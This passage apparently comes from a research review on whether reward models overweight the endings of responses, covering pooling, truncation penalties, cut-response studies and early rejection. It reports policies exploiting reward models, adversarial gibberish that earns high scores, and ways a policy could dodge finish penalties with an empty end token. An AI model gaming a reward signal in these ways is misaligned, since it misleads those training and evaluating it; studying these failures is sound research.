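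In the same work, Movva and colleagues tested the data's influence directly. LMArena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of harmful content. A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on their votes chose the safe response on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained again. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no loss on other kinds of question.

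### Preference signals in the first half of a response

If raters judged responses mainly by how they end, a reward model that never saw an ending should learn little from their labels. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained such a model for a different purpose. They cut both responses in every training pair to the same fraction of their length, used the shortened pairs to train a reward model based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and tested it on RewardBench.

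| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Training on only the first halves of responses matched or improved accuracy on three of the four datasets and lowered it by 0.6 points on UltraFeedback. SHP consists of Reddit posts written by people, so the result is not limited to text from language models, which tend to commit to an answer early. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. One response opens with the right answer and the other with the wrong one, so the first sentence is enough to choose between them.

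This counts against endings having a special role in the preference data, because the cut removed every closing question, summary and final line from training, and the models still ranked pairs about as well. It also fits Nikulkov's finding that missing text only partly explains why midpoint scores are inaccurate.

The totals are less stable than they look. Nearly all of RLHFlow's gain came from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. With the Skywork data, reasoning improved by 7 points at the 50% cut while ordinary chat fell by 7.5. Swings this large suggest that some of the differences are due to chance in training a small model.

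Cutting by percentage also leaves some style cues in place. Half of a 300-word response is still longer than half of a 200-word one, and a response with headings and bold text usually has some in its first half. The models could have learned the same length and format biases from the shortened data.

Qi and colleagues' result shows that endings are unnecessary for learning most of these preferences. But they did not train on second halves, which might have worked just as well. Endings could repeat the earlier information, and a reward model trained on full responses could rely on the ending for it.

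### Three repairs that keep the pooling

Three methods from 2026 reduce style biases in trained reward models without retraining them or changing how they pool hidden states. The methods intervene at different points, which gives some indication of how a style cue comes to affect the score. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, but the methods were tested on different models.

| Method | What it changes | Before | After |
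|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM, average of six models | Format features in early layers | 46.2% | 53.5% |
| CIRM on GRM | 1.7% of neurons | 45.7% | 47.6% |
| CIRM on FsfairX | 0.085% of neurons | 49.8% | 49.0% |
| BiasReducer, average of five models | Weights of the scoring head | 52.5% | 60.8% |

**SteerRM.** Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown, each with a copy that lacked only the formatting marks. They ran both versions through a reward model and used existing sparse autoencoders to find features that were reliably more active on the formatted version. SteerRM sets the ten strongest of these features to zero while the reward model scores a response. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on Hard pairs, but fell by 1 point on Normal pairs and by 5.1 on Easy pairs, where formatting had been helping. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from about 42 points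 to 30, so most of the effect of formatting remained.

Sun and colleagues searched only layers 0 to 9 of 32, because the autoencoders reproduced the states of later layers poorly. Most of the format features they found were in layers 1 to 3. They left special tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, unedited, so the method works by removing format information from the ordinary tokens before the last token can use it.

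The *preference* for formatting need not sit in the early layers. The autoencoders came from the original Llama model, which already had features for bold markers before any reward training, and a model can detect bold text without rewarding it. When Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in a Skywork model and suppressed them in the Tulu 3 reward model, accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. The two models share an architecture and the same format features but evidently give those features different weight, as one would expect if the weight came from training.

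Shinoda and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity at the last token rises or falls with one of five properties of the response: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Most of these neurons were in early layers. Their method, causal intervention for reward models (CIRM), replaces each such neuron's activity with its median value, so that it no longer differs between responses. The gains were small and mixed. For example, the reward model FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0% on RewardBench pairs where the correct answer was shorter.

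A much cruder correction did better on that measure. Subtracting one point from the score for every 1,000 characters raised FsfairX's accuracy to 85.1% on the same pairs, but lowered it from 95.1% to 93.5% on pairs with a longer correct answer. On RM-Bench, its accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points on Hard pairs and fell by 6 on Easy pairs. Length evidently affects FsfairX's score through more than the neurons that CIRM edits. CIRM had more effect on GRM, where it edited far more neurons. Llama 3 models trained on GRM's choices won 41.9% of length-adjusted AlpacaEval comparisons with CIRM and 37.5% without it.

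**BiasReducer.** Liu and colleagues edit only the head's weights, w. For a property such as length, they first estimate C, the direction in which hidden states tend to move as responses get longer. They then replace w with

w′ = w − λ · (w·C)/(C·C) · C

where λ sets the strength of the edit. With λ = 1, the new weights ignore that direction completely. For a simplified example, suppose the hidden state has just two numbers, one for quality and one for length, and w = (1, 0.5). A good short answer with the state (2, 1) scores 2.5, and a worse long answer with the state (1, 4) scores 3. Removing the length direction leaves w′ = (1, 0). The scores become 2 and 1, and the better answer wins.

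Fein and colleagues also remove bias directions, each for a bias they chose in advance. BiasReducer prepares edits for several properties, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery, and chooses among them by how strongly each affects the scores on a new dataset, without needing preference labels from that dataset. Accuracy rose by 8.3 points on Hard pairs, by 18.0 on the style-conflict test, and by 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench, another bias benchmark. Retraining with one existing method raised accuracy by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points.

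This repair is the most informative one about pooling. The edit does not change hₙ, so when the edited model chose the better answer, the information it needed was already in the last token's state. In those pairs, the head had given too much weight to style, and it learned its weights from preference data. But even after the edit, the five models averaged only 50.8% on the style-conflict test. Removing the influence of style took them from systematically wrong to right about half the time, so something else must explain why they did no better.

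The edit also reduced exploitation of the reward model. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, once with an unedited Mistral reward model and once with the edited version. Before training, the Qwen3 model's answers averaged 274 words, and an independent AI judge rated their quality at 4.24 out of 10. The answers averaged 331 words and scored 4.29 after training with the unedited reward model, compared with 285 words and 4.53 after training with the edited one.

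Together, the repairs suggest that early layers detect formatting, later layers carry this information to the last token, and the head turns it into part of the score. Interrupting this process at any step weakens the bias, so the place where a repair works does not identify the cause.

### How the data and the readout could both contribute

All of these results are compatible with the architectural explanation. The experiments with added and deleted pairs changed the data but kept the architecture, so they could not reveal an effect of pooling. They also did not test whether the same sentence in bold raises the reward more at the end of a response than at the start. If raters value it equally in both positions, a reward model that copies their preferences should too, while a readout that favours nearby tokens would give it a larger bonus at the end.

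The experiments with shortened responses give some support to the architectural explanation. If the signals in preference data are mostly available early in a response, the data offer little reason to give endings *extra* weight. Any extra weight must then have another cause, and the readout is an obvious candidate. But the same finding is a problem for one version of the architectural explanation, which needs late cues that separate training pairs well. The closing question in HH-RLHF is a late cue, but it separates the pairs only weakly.

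The location of the length neurons may also matter. Shinoda and colleagues found most of them in the part of attention that computes queries, the vectors a token uses to select which other tokens to draw on. They consider this reasonable because only the last token's query can reach the whole context. If so, length is easy to read at the last token, where the head computes the score. But they measured activity only at the last token, so they could not have found length neurons at other positions. Length might be just as easy to read from an average of the model's states across tokens.

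The closing question gives a rough measure of amplification. A difference of 8 points means a win rate of about 54% for the response with the question and 46% for the one without. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16. A reward model that only reproduced the preference in HH-RLHF should therefore add roughly 0.16 for a generic closing question. One that added 1 would predict a win rate of 73%, far above the roughly 54% in the data.

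Such an excess would still not show that the readout is the cause, since training might exaggerate any frequent cue. Researchers could settle this by adapting the method Zhang and colleagues used to implant biases. They could add a few hundred pairs to the training data in which the preferred response contains an extra stock sentence, half of the time at the start and half at the end, then train one reward model with last-token pooling and another with averaging. Since the data would reward both positions equally, if only the last-token model gave the sentence a larger bonus at the end, the difference would have to come from the pooling.

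## The view that endings deserve extra weight

A strong reaction to an ending is sometimes correct, though both explanations so far treat it as a fault. Suppose someone asks when a meeting starts, and the response is "The meeting is at three. Sorry, it is at four." The last five words correct the answer if the meeting is at four and make it wrong if the meeting is at three, so a reward model that barely reacted to them would be a bad judge of this response.

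If the response ends with "Hope you have a great day" instead of the correction, it still gives three as the time, right or wrong, so a sound reward model's score should hardly change. The Bradley-Terry model gives the size of the change each ending should make. If the meeting is at four and 95% of people would prefer the response with the correction, the correction should raise the score by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If 52% would prefer the response with the wish, the wish should raise it by about 0.08. The two endings come at the same place and are about equally long, but the correction should raise the score more than thirty times as much.

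A later sentence can retract an earlier one, while the reverse is rare. The end is also where many responses state a conclusion or the answer to a math problem. But many endings only repeat what came before. Qi and colleagues' reward models ranked responses about as well when trained on only the first halves as when trained on full responses, so endings that overturn the rest are probably uncommon in ordinary preference data. The argument supports reacting strongly to particular endings rather than giving more weight to whatever comes last.

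### What the last token can draw on

A score read at the last token can still reflect the beginning of the response, because causal attention lets that token draw on everything before it. In the meeting example, the hidden state at "three" is the same with and without the correction, and only the states from "Sorry" onward can reflect the change of time. The last token can draw on both times and the word that connects them. Averaging the hidden states would mix in those from before the correction, but it would also include the later ones. *You Only Judge Once* compared the two methods and found nearly the same accuracy, 64.8% for the last token and 64.6% for the mean.

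*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) offers indirect evidence on whether models use early text. It measured how far a language model's hidden state moved after small edits to the first or second half of a prompt. In the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, smaller models reacted more to edits in the second half, and larger models reacted more to edits in the first. In Qwen1.5, this shift had occurred by 4 billion parameters. A late hidden state can evidently be very sensitive to early text. However, the edits were to prompts rather than responses, and a large movement in the hidden state may have little effect on a reward model's score.

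### The penalty for unfinished responses

Many training programs have a fixed rule that gives a low reward to any response that does not finish, whatever it contains. An early version appears in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a chosen style. Each continuation had 24 tokens, and its reward was −1 if it had no full stop between tokens 16 and 24. Summaries needed a line break between tokens 55 and 75. The paper used these rules because people find it easier to compare texts that stop at a natural break, and the full stop was a "crude approximation" of one.

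In a walk-through of the 2019 code, Huang and colleagues show that the program cut each continuation at the full stop, scored the result with the reward model, and then replaced the score with −1 if the full stop was missing. The policy (the language model in training) never received the reward model's own score for such a text. Ziegler and colleagues had scaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on samples from the original language model, so −1 was one standard deviation below average. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about one in six of those samples would have scored even lower.

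Later programs check for the end-of-sequence token instead. For summarization, Huang and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any summary that did not end with this token within 53 tokens. An unfinished summary's reward would otherwise be undefined, and they note that the rule also discourages long summaries.

A little algebra gives the incentive to finish. Let p be the probability that the policy finishes, m the average score of its finished responses, and c the fixed reward for unfinished ones. The expected reward is

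p·m + (1 − p)·c

so, with m held constant, raising p pays only if m is greater than c. The constant of −1 does not guarantee this. Two of Huang and colleagues' finished summaries, both from the model trained only by imitation, scored −3.42 and −3.99. On those two posts, running on past the limit would have earned more than finishing. After PPO training, summaries of the same posts scored 2.87 and 1.33, and finishing was then worth 3.87 and 2.33 points.

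Huang and colleagues report that their trained models always learned to end summaries properly, but the penalty may not be the only reason. They also used a separate padding token, which kept the end marker in the training loss during the earlier imitation stage. When padding and the end marker share a token, the program often leaves the marker out of the loss, and the model does not learn when to stop.

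*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a harsher version of the rule. It gives cut-off responses a reward such as −10, low enough that almost any response would get a higher reward by finishing. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation instead recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the reward model's score, 1 in its example, so the reward still includes the model's untrained output. One of Huang and colleagues' examples breaks off at "You're in a" and scores −6.72. Subtracting 1 would lower the reward to −7.72, whereas replacing the score with −1 would raise it.

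All these programs check for an end-of-sequence token, not for a completed thought. A policy that wrote "The meeting is at" and then that token would escape the penalty. Only the reward model could score that response lower, and only if it had learned to do so from preference data. The rule also makes trained policies harder to study, because a policy may learn to end responses neatly because of the penalty even if the reward model has no ending bias.

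### Responses cut off by a length limit

A flat penalty is harder to defend for long reasoning, where the length limit may cut off a response that was going well. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the penalty can punish sound reasoning just for being long, and so give the policy a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid. One alternative is to leave cut-off responses out of the policy's updates, which raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36 points.

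Leaving cut-off responses out of training can also remove the incentive to finish. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 200 programming problems, with responses limited to 32,768 tokens. They dropped cut-off responses from the updates of both the policy and the critic, the network that estimates the expected reward. The average reward of finished responses rose, but the share of responses that hit the limit approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low.

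The reason is that the critic's training data affects whether training encourages the policy to finish its responses. Suppose finished responses earn 0.6 on average, cut-off ones earn 0, and half are cut off. A critic trained only on finished responses predicts 0.6, so the average finished response has an advantage of 0 and the policy gets no push toward finishing. A critic trained on all responses predicts 0.3, which gives the average finished response an advantage of +0.3. Zhou and colleagues prove a general version for an accurate critic, treating each response as a single choice. They show that dropping cut-off responses from both the critic's training and the policy's updates maximizes the average reward *given* that the response finishes, regardless of how likely it is to finish. Of the three options they compared, training the critic on every response but updating the policy only on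 finished ones gave the highest reward. Using cut-off responses to train both the critic and the policy led to repeated collapses.

*DAPO* also uses a graded length penalty, which is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then falls linearly to −1 at 20,480. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, so a correct answer with 18,432 tokens gets 0.5 after the penalty. Adding this penalty on top of two other changes raised the AIME score from 38 to 41.

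The best way to treat cut-off responses seems to depend on the task and the length limit. On an arithmetic puzzle, *VL Norm* (2025) found that neither of *DAPO*'s methods helped. Leaving cut-off responses out produced the longest responses, and the graded penalty produced the shortest, which limited exploration. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that penalizing cut-off responses added a lot of noise under short limits and made little difference at 24,000 tokens, but at 32,000 it worked better than leaving them out. This makes sense if a missing ending is weak evidence of bad reasoning under a short limit and stronger evidence under a long one.

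A policy can fail to learn to stop even when no length limit is involved. In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, a 2025 paper on training from demonstrations, almost every token received a non-negative reward and the end-of-sequence token's reward did not stand out, so longer responses accumulated more reward and length grew out of control. Giving a single reward for the whole response at the end-of-sequence token fixed the problem.

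### A placement test

An experiment on ending bias has to distinguish endings like the correction about the meeting from endings like the friendly wish. One way is to make the same edit at the start, in the middle and at the end of a finished response, and have independent judges compare each edited version with the original. If a share s of the judges prefers the edited version, the Bradley-Terry model gives a justified score change of ln(s/(1 − s)). The excess is the reward model's actual score change minus the justified one. An excess at the end counts as ending bias unless the same excess also appears at the start and in the middle, in which case it is a general bias, such as a format or length bias.

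The numbers below are invented. One edit adds the friendly wish to a travel plan, and the other makes one of three equally important train times wrong.

| Edit | Place | Judges preferring the edit | Justified change | Actual change | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly wish | Start | 40% | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Friendly wish | Middle | 40% | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Friendly wish | End | 50% | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
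| Wrong time | Start | 10% | −2.2 | −1.2 | +1.0 |
| Wrong time | Middle | 10% | −2.2 | −1.3 | +0.9 |
| Wrong time | End | 10% | −2.2 | −2.2 | 0 |

The friendly wish shows an ending bias. Judges are indifferent to it at the end of a response, but the model adds 0.6 to the score, which amounts to predicting that 65% of people would prefer the response with the wish. Judges dislike the wish earlier in a response because it is out of place there, so the model would have been wrong to score it the same in all three places.

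The model penalizes the wrong train time most when it comes at the end, and that penalty is correct. The penalty is too small when the error comes early. This would still distort best-of-N selection, since a plan with an early error would score a full point higher than an equally bad plan with a late one. The fix would be to increase the penalty for early errors, because reducing the penalty for late ones would make those scores wrong too.

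For the test, scores and judgments must be on a common scale. Suppose a reward model's score changes by twice the justified amount after every edit. The excess will be largest for the edits that matter most, which are often at the end, so the model will appear to have an ending bias. Fitting one scaling factor for each model on ordinary response pairs would correct most of this error.

The people who labelled the training data are a poor choice of judges, because the reward model may have learned their shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters that trained it. Their raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, although the model had mostly copied sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the raters checked for copying as a quick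 way to judge accuracy.

AI judges may themselves favour endings. *C2-Faith* (2026) inserted errors at different steps of a chain of reasoning and asked three models to find them. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better when the error came late, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did about equally well wherever the error was but found fewer errors overall. If a judge overlooks early errors, it will underestimate the justified change for an edit at the start, and a reward model with the same weakness will pass the test. Telling the judges where the edit is should help.

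### What each view predicts

The three views differ in the excess they expect at the end and in what should reduce it.

| View | Excess at the end | Edits that show it | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The readout is at fault | Larger than elsewhere | Many kinds, including edits that the training labels value equally in every place | Different pooling with the same data |
| The data are at fault | Larger than elsewhere | Edits that the training labels favour or punish more at the end | Different labels with the same pooling |
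| Endings deserve their weight | About zero | None, because large reactions match large changes in quality | Nothing needs reducing |

The wrong train time would also fit the readout view, even if the end gets no excess weight, because a readout that favours nearby tokens could underweight early errors. Different views can also be right about different edits. For example, a reward model might react correctly to a late correction but overrate a closing question because its raters liked closing questions.

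*Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for long answers, comes closest to running this test. It grouped responses by where their errors were and measured how often reward models detected the errors. A scoring model did better when errors came near the end, while a generative model did better with errors at the beginning or end than in the middle. *Long-form RewardBench* suggests that the scoring model learns to concentrate on the later part of a sequence because both sequences in a training pair open with the same instruction and differ only later. That would explain why the model attends more to the response than to the prompt, but not why it attends more to the end of the response than to its beginning, since two responses usually differ from their first sentence. Detection rates also don't measure how much an error changes the score, so a model that penalizes late errors too much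 and one that penalizes early errors too little could get the same result.

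## What happens to the score when part of a response is cut

Cutting a response is a cruder test than making the same edit in several places, but researchers have done it much more often. If a reward model relied mainly on endings, removing the end should change its scores and choices far more than removing the beginning. Xu, Dong and colleagues at Salesforce tried both cuts on solutions to math problems in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025). Removing the end often changed the scores more, but in some models the two cuts harmed the choice between solutions to a similar degree.

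### Four cuts to a math solution

Xu and colleagues tested four reward models that estimate how likely a solution is to be correct. Three are process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Two of these are from the Skywork-o1 series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the other is built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The fourth reward model, built on the same Llama model, is an outcome reward model, trained to score a solution by whether its final answer is correct.

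Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3.2 models wrote solutions to problems from five collections, ranging from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad questions (OlympiadBench). Xu and colleagues counted each line of a solution as a step and made four reduced versions of the input: one without the question, one without the first half of the steps, one without the last half, and one with no steps, only the boxed final answer.

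The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each question and measured the absolute difference between each solution's scores before and after the cut. This part of the study used only the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, on four of the collections. Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Removing the last half often changed them more than removing the first half. Leaving only the answer changed them most, especially on OlympiadBench and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

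The result for the bare answer counts against the simplest version of the readout view. The answer box is the end of the solution, so a model that scored solutions only by their endings should have given the box alone nearly the same score as the full text.

### The effect on best-of-N selection

Xu and colleagues then used the cut solutions for best-of-N selection. The reward model scored them, and the team checked whether the top-ranked one had the right answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent over four collections.

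| Reward model | N | No selection | Nothing cut | No question | No first half | No last half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process, 1.5B | 4 | 64.4 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 |
| Skywork process, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Skywork process, 7B | 4 | 64.4 | 65.8 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Skywork process, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama process, 8B | 4 | 24.8 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
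| Llama process, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.7 |
| Llama outcome, 8B | 4 | 24.8 | 31.8 | 29.8 | 29.5 | 30.5 |
| Llama outcome, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 |

(For the larger Skywork model without the last half at N = 16, the paper prints an average of 64.5, but its four columns average 65.5.)

The drops in the Skywork rows look small because selection had added little accuracy to begin with. At N = 4, selecting with the smaller model raised accuracy from 64.4% to 66.2%, and removing the first half of each solution eliminated that entire gain. Removing the last half lowered accuracy less than removing the first half at N = 4, but more at N = 16. At N = 8, both Skywork models did slightly worse without the last half than no selection, with 64.2% and 64.3%. Chance can move accuracy on 500 problems by a point or two, so I would not read much into the order of these rows.

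The Llama results are more informative because selection gained up to 10 points there. At N = 8, the process model gained 8.2 points. It kept 6.0 of them when the first half of the response was cut and 4.9 when the second half was cut. The outcome model gained 10.4 points and kept 7.4 without the first half and 7.8 without the second half. The outcome model is the closest of the four to an ordinary sequence-level reward model, and its choices didn't depend more on endings than on beginnings.

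Xu and colleagues also changed the question instead of removing it. When they paired each solution with a question from another problem, the outcome model's accuracy at N = 8 fell from 35.2% to 24.0%, slightly worse than no selection. Replacing only the numbers in the question changed the smaller Skywork model's scores more than deleting the whole question did, especially on GSM8K. The model computes the score from its final state, and the question is the text furthest from that point, so early text can clearly affect the score.

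A solution usually repeats enough of its question for a reward model to score it without the question. The same model's score may still change a lot when the question and the solution don't match. A small change in score after a cut is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the missing text. This weakens Zang's conclusion that reward models lose the meaning of the prompt, which was based partly on masking sequences from the front.

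### Why scores can move more than rankings

Suppose a cut changes the score of solution i to

r*ᵢ = rᵢ − c + eᵢ

where c is a drop shared by all the solutions to a question and eᵢ is specific to one of them. The measure |r − r*| includes both parts, but the ranking depends only on the differences in eᵢ. If three solutions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and a cut lowers each by 0.4, the scores have moved a lot and the best solution is still the best. If two solutions score 0.81 and 0.80 and the cut swaps those scores, they have barely moved, but the winner is different. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so a shared drop would have no effect on its training updates either.

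Accuracy is even less sensitive, because it doesn't change when one correct solution replaces another. The Qwen model solved 95.7% of the GSM8K problems without any selection, so most changes of winner there were probably from one correct solution to another.

Xu and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare the order of the candidates before and after a cut. Removing the question changed the order least. Removing the first half of the steps changed it much more, so the beginning of a solution affects its rank even when the ending is intact.

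### What a missing ending should do to the score

A good process reward model should change its score when the last half of a solution is missing. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes the score at each step as the probability, based only on the text so far, that the final answer will be correct. Xu and colleagues took the score at the last step present, which judges a finished answer if the solution is complete but estimates the chance of reaching a correct one if the last half has been cut.

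The size of the change is easy to work out for an ideal model. Suppose a half-finished solution has a probability q of reaching the right answer, and the model can tell at the end whether it did. The score then rises from q to 1 with probability q, and falls from q to 0 with probability 1 − q. The average absolute change is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

For q = 0.7, this change is 0.42, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of it is bias. Removing the first half leaves the answer in place, so an ideal model's score might change much less. The larger shifts after removing the last half are therefore consistent both with a readout that gives endings the weight they deserve and with one that gives them too much.

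Cut text can also differ from the models' training data. A process model is trained on solutions that start at the beginning and stop partway, so a solution missing its last half resembles its training data. A solution that starts in the middle doesn't, and a bare answer box resembles it even less, which may be why the bare box changed the scores most. For an outcome model trained on complete solutions, both halves are unlike the training data. Replacing the last half with a different complete ending would avoid this problem.

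### A late jump in the scores of nonsense responses

Cutting a response changes its score most dramatically when the response is adversarial nonsense. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied nonsense responses that get high scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model. They cut the responses at each multiple of 256 tokens and scored each shortened version. The shortest versions had negative average scores, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The full 2,048-token responses averaged above +30, but without their last 256 tokens they averaged about +7, well below the +17.48 that the model gave to GPT-5's reference answers.

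The last 256 tokens, an eighth of the text, therefore raised the score by more than 23 points. A score read from the last token can thus change a lot over a short final stretch. But the experiment did not score those tokens alone or after a different beginning, so the jump may depend on the whole sequence. Zhang, Huo and colleagues suggest that the reward model reacts to the pattern only once it is long enough. The attack also targeted a high score only at full length, so any cut might have spoiled the effect. No comparable jump has turned up in ordinary answers.

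### An accidental cut in RewardBench

Software can also accidentally remove the end of a response. The maintainers of RewardBench found a case after a user reported that one reward model's accuracy on the same data was 42.9% when the program processed one example at a time, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes the search for the cause.

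One fault was in the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens. Its truncation setting shortens any input above a maximum length. With this setting on, the tokenizer for a Mistral-based reward model removed the last tokens of some sequences and did not add an end-of-sequence token, although the maintainers had configured it to add one. In a printed batch of five sequences, two lacked this token.

The standard Hugging Face class reads the score at the marker that ends the response. If a cut removes that marker, the score may come from a word in the middle of a sentence, and Huang and colleagues' token-by-token scores suggest that reading slightly too early can make a large difference. A model that averaged its hidden states would probably be less affected by losing a few tokens out of several hundred. This is a weakness of last-token pooling, but a model could have it without favouring any kind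 of ending, because it concerns where the software reads the score.

The maintainers turned truncation off and moved the padding to the left. Accuracy for the reward model in the user's report went from 43.1% to 46.6% with one example at a time, and from 47.7% to 46.7% with five. Because they changed both settings together, the closer agreement between the two figures can't be credited to truncation alone, and they describe the tokenizer fault as potentially unrelated to the original complaint. An experiment that cuts responses on purpose has the same problem if the shortened text lacks its end marker, because it changes both the text and the kind of token at which the score is read.

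### Stopping weak candidates early

Best-of-N selection uses most of its computing time on responses it then discards. Early rejection saves some of that time by scoring responses while the language model is still writing them and stopping those with low scores. This works only if partial scores predict final ones, so research on early rejection shows how much ordinary endings change the candidates' ranking.

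*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts with more responses than the computer's memory could hold at full length. Whenever memory is about to run out, the program scores the unfinished responses, drops a fixed share with the lowest scores, and continues the rest. In one example, a Llama 3 model wrote 1,000 responses to a request for help with breaking into a bank account. The response with the highest final score, a refusal, scored 2.92 after 256 tokens and 8.19 at the end. Stopping every response that scored below 2.92 at 256 tokens would have kept this refusal and saved about 85.5% of the tokens. The method drops a fixed share instead because that threshold is only known after the responses are finished.

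Dropping half the responses each time still worked well in practice. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the program's final choices to those of best-of-120 in 66% of comparisons on average, compared with 63% for ordinary best-of-N with 3,840 full responses.

Other studies report correlations between partial and final scores. *InCo-DPO* (2025) scored the first 100 tokens of responses with ArmoRM, and *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) used a small DeBERTa reward model on 50 prompts, with responses of up to 128 tokens. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) used process reward models on math solutions. Its "final" score is the one at the end of the current step, so its correlations don't show how well an early score predicts the score of the whole solution.

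| Study | Text scored | Correlation with the later score |
|---|---|---|
| *InCo-DPO* | First 100 tokens | 0.81 |
| *Adaptive Blockwise Search* | First quarter | 0.51 |
| *Adaptive Blockwise Search* | First three quarters | 0.97 |
| Cheshmi and colleagues | First 32 tokens of a step | about 0.78 |
| Cheshmi and colleagues | First 64 tokens of a step | above 0.9 |

A simple model from Cheshmi and colleagues helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose each of a response's L tokens adds an independent random amount to the score, with the same variance s². The score after τ tokens has variance τs², the final score has variance Ls², and their covariance is τs², because they share the first τ tokens. The correlation is therefore

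τs² / √(τs² · Ls²) = √(τ/L)

If every token counts equally, the correlation between the partial response's score and the final score should be 0.50 after a quarter of the response and 0.87 after three quarters. If the last tokens count for more, both correlations should be lower. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* reports 0.51 and 0.97. The score after three quarters left about 6% of the variance in final scores unexplained, compared with the 25% that equal weights would leave.

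These figures show no sign of extra weight on endings, but they may overstate how closely partial scores match final ones. Some responses finish before the cut, so their partial and final scores are identical, as *InCo-DPO* notes for its own data. DeBERTa also has bidirectional attention, so it is a poor stand-in for a causal model whose score is computed at the last token.

A high correlation between the scores for the first half of a response and the whole doesn't rule out ending bias, because ordinary responses are consistent. One that starts by refusing usually ends by refusing, so a reward model that looked only at the last sentence of its input could still give the half and the whole similar scores. High correlations show that natural endings seldom reorder the candidates, but not how the model would score a response whose ending didn't fit the rest, such as one with a late correction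 or an added stock phrase. The same consistency may explain why Qi and colleagues could train reward models on the first halves of responses with so little loss.

Scores for partial responses are much worse than scores for full responses at predicting which response people prefer. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut both replies in each HH-RLHF pair to the same length and checked how often the opening of the preferred reply scored higher. The preferred opening scored higher 57% of the time at 5 tokens and only 60% at 50 tokens, although replies average about 70 tokens. For comparison, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* reports a rank correlation of 0.42 between scores after the first quarter of a response and final scores, which means that about 71% of pairs were already in their final order.

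The two results measure different things, since reward models also disagree with many human labels when they read whole replies. Xie and colleagues' figures are closer to Nikulkov's, in which most standard reward models were near chance at the midpoint. Xie and colleagues also found that the gap between the two scores opens early. A 13-billion-parameter model reached 63% of its maximum gap after 15 tokens, while a DeBERTa model took about 35 tokens to reach the same percentage. A reward model can thus give two replies very different scores early on, and often score the wrong one higher.

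Early rejection turns such errors into lost answers because, as *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026) points out, a rejected candidate is never reconsidered. Cheshmi and colleagues' detailed results include clear losses, although they say their method saves computing time without reducing accuracy. A Llama model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 46.2% to 39.6% when a search with four candidates dropped the weak ones after 32 tokens of each step, and from 51.4% to 47.2% with 64 candidates. But a Qwen model's accuracy on questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, rose from 37.9% to 41.5% with four candidates.

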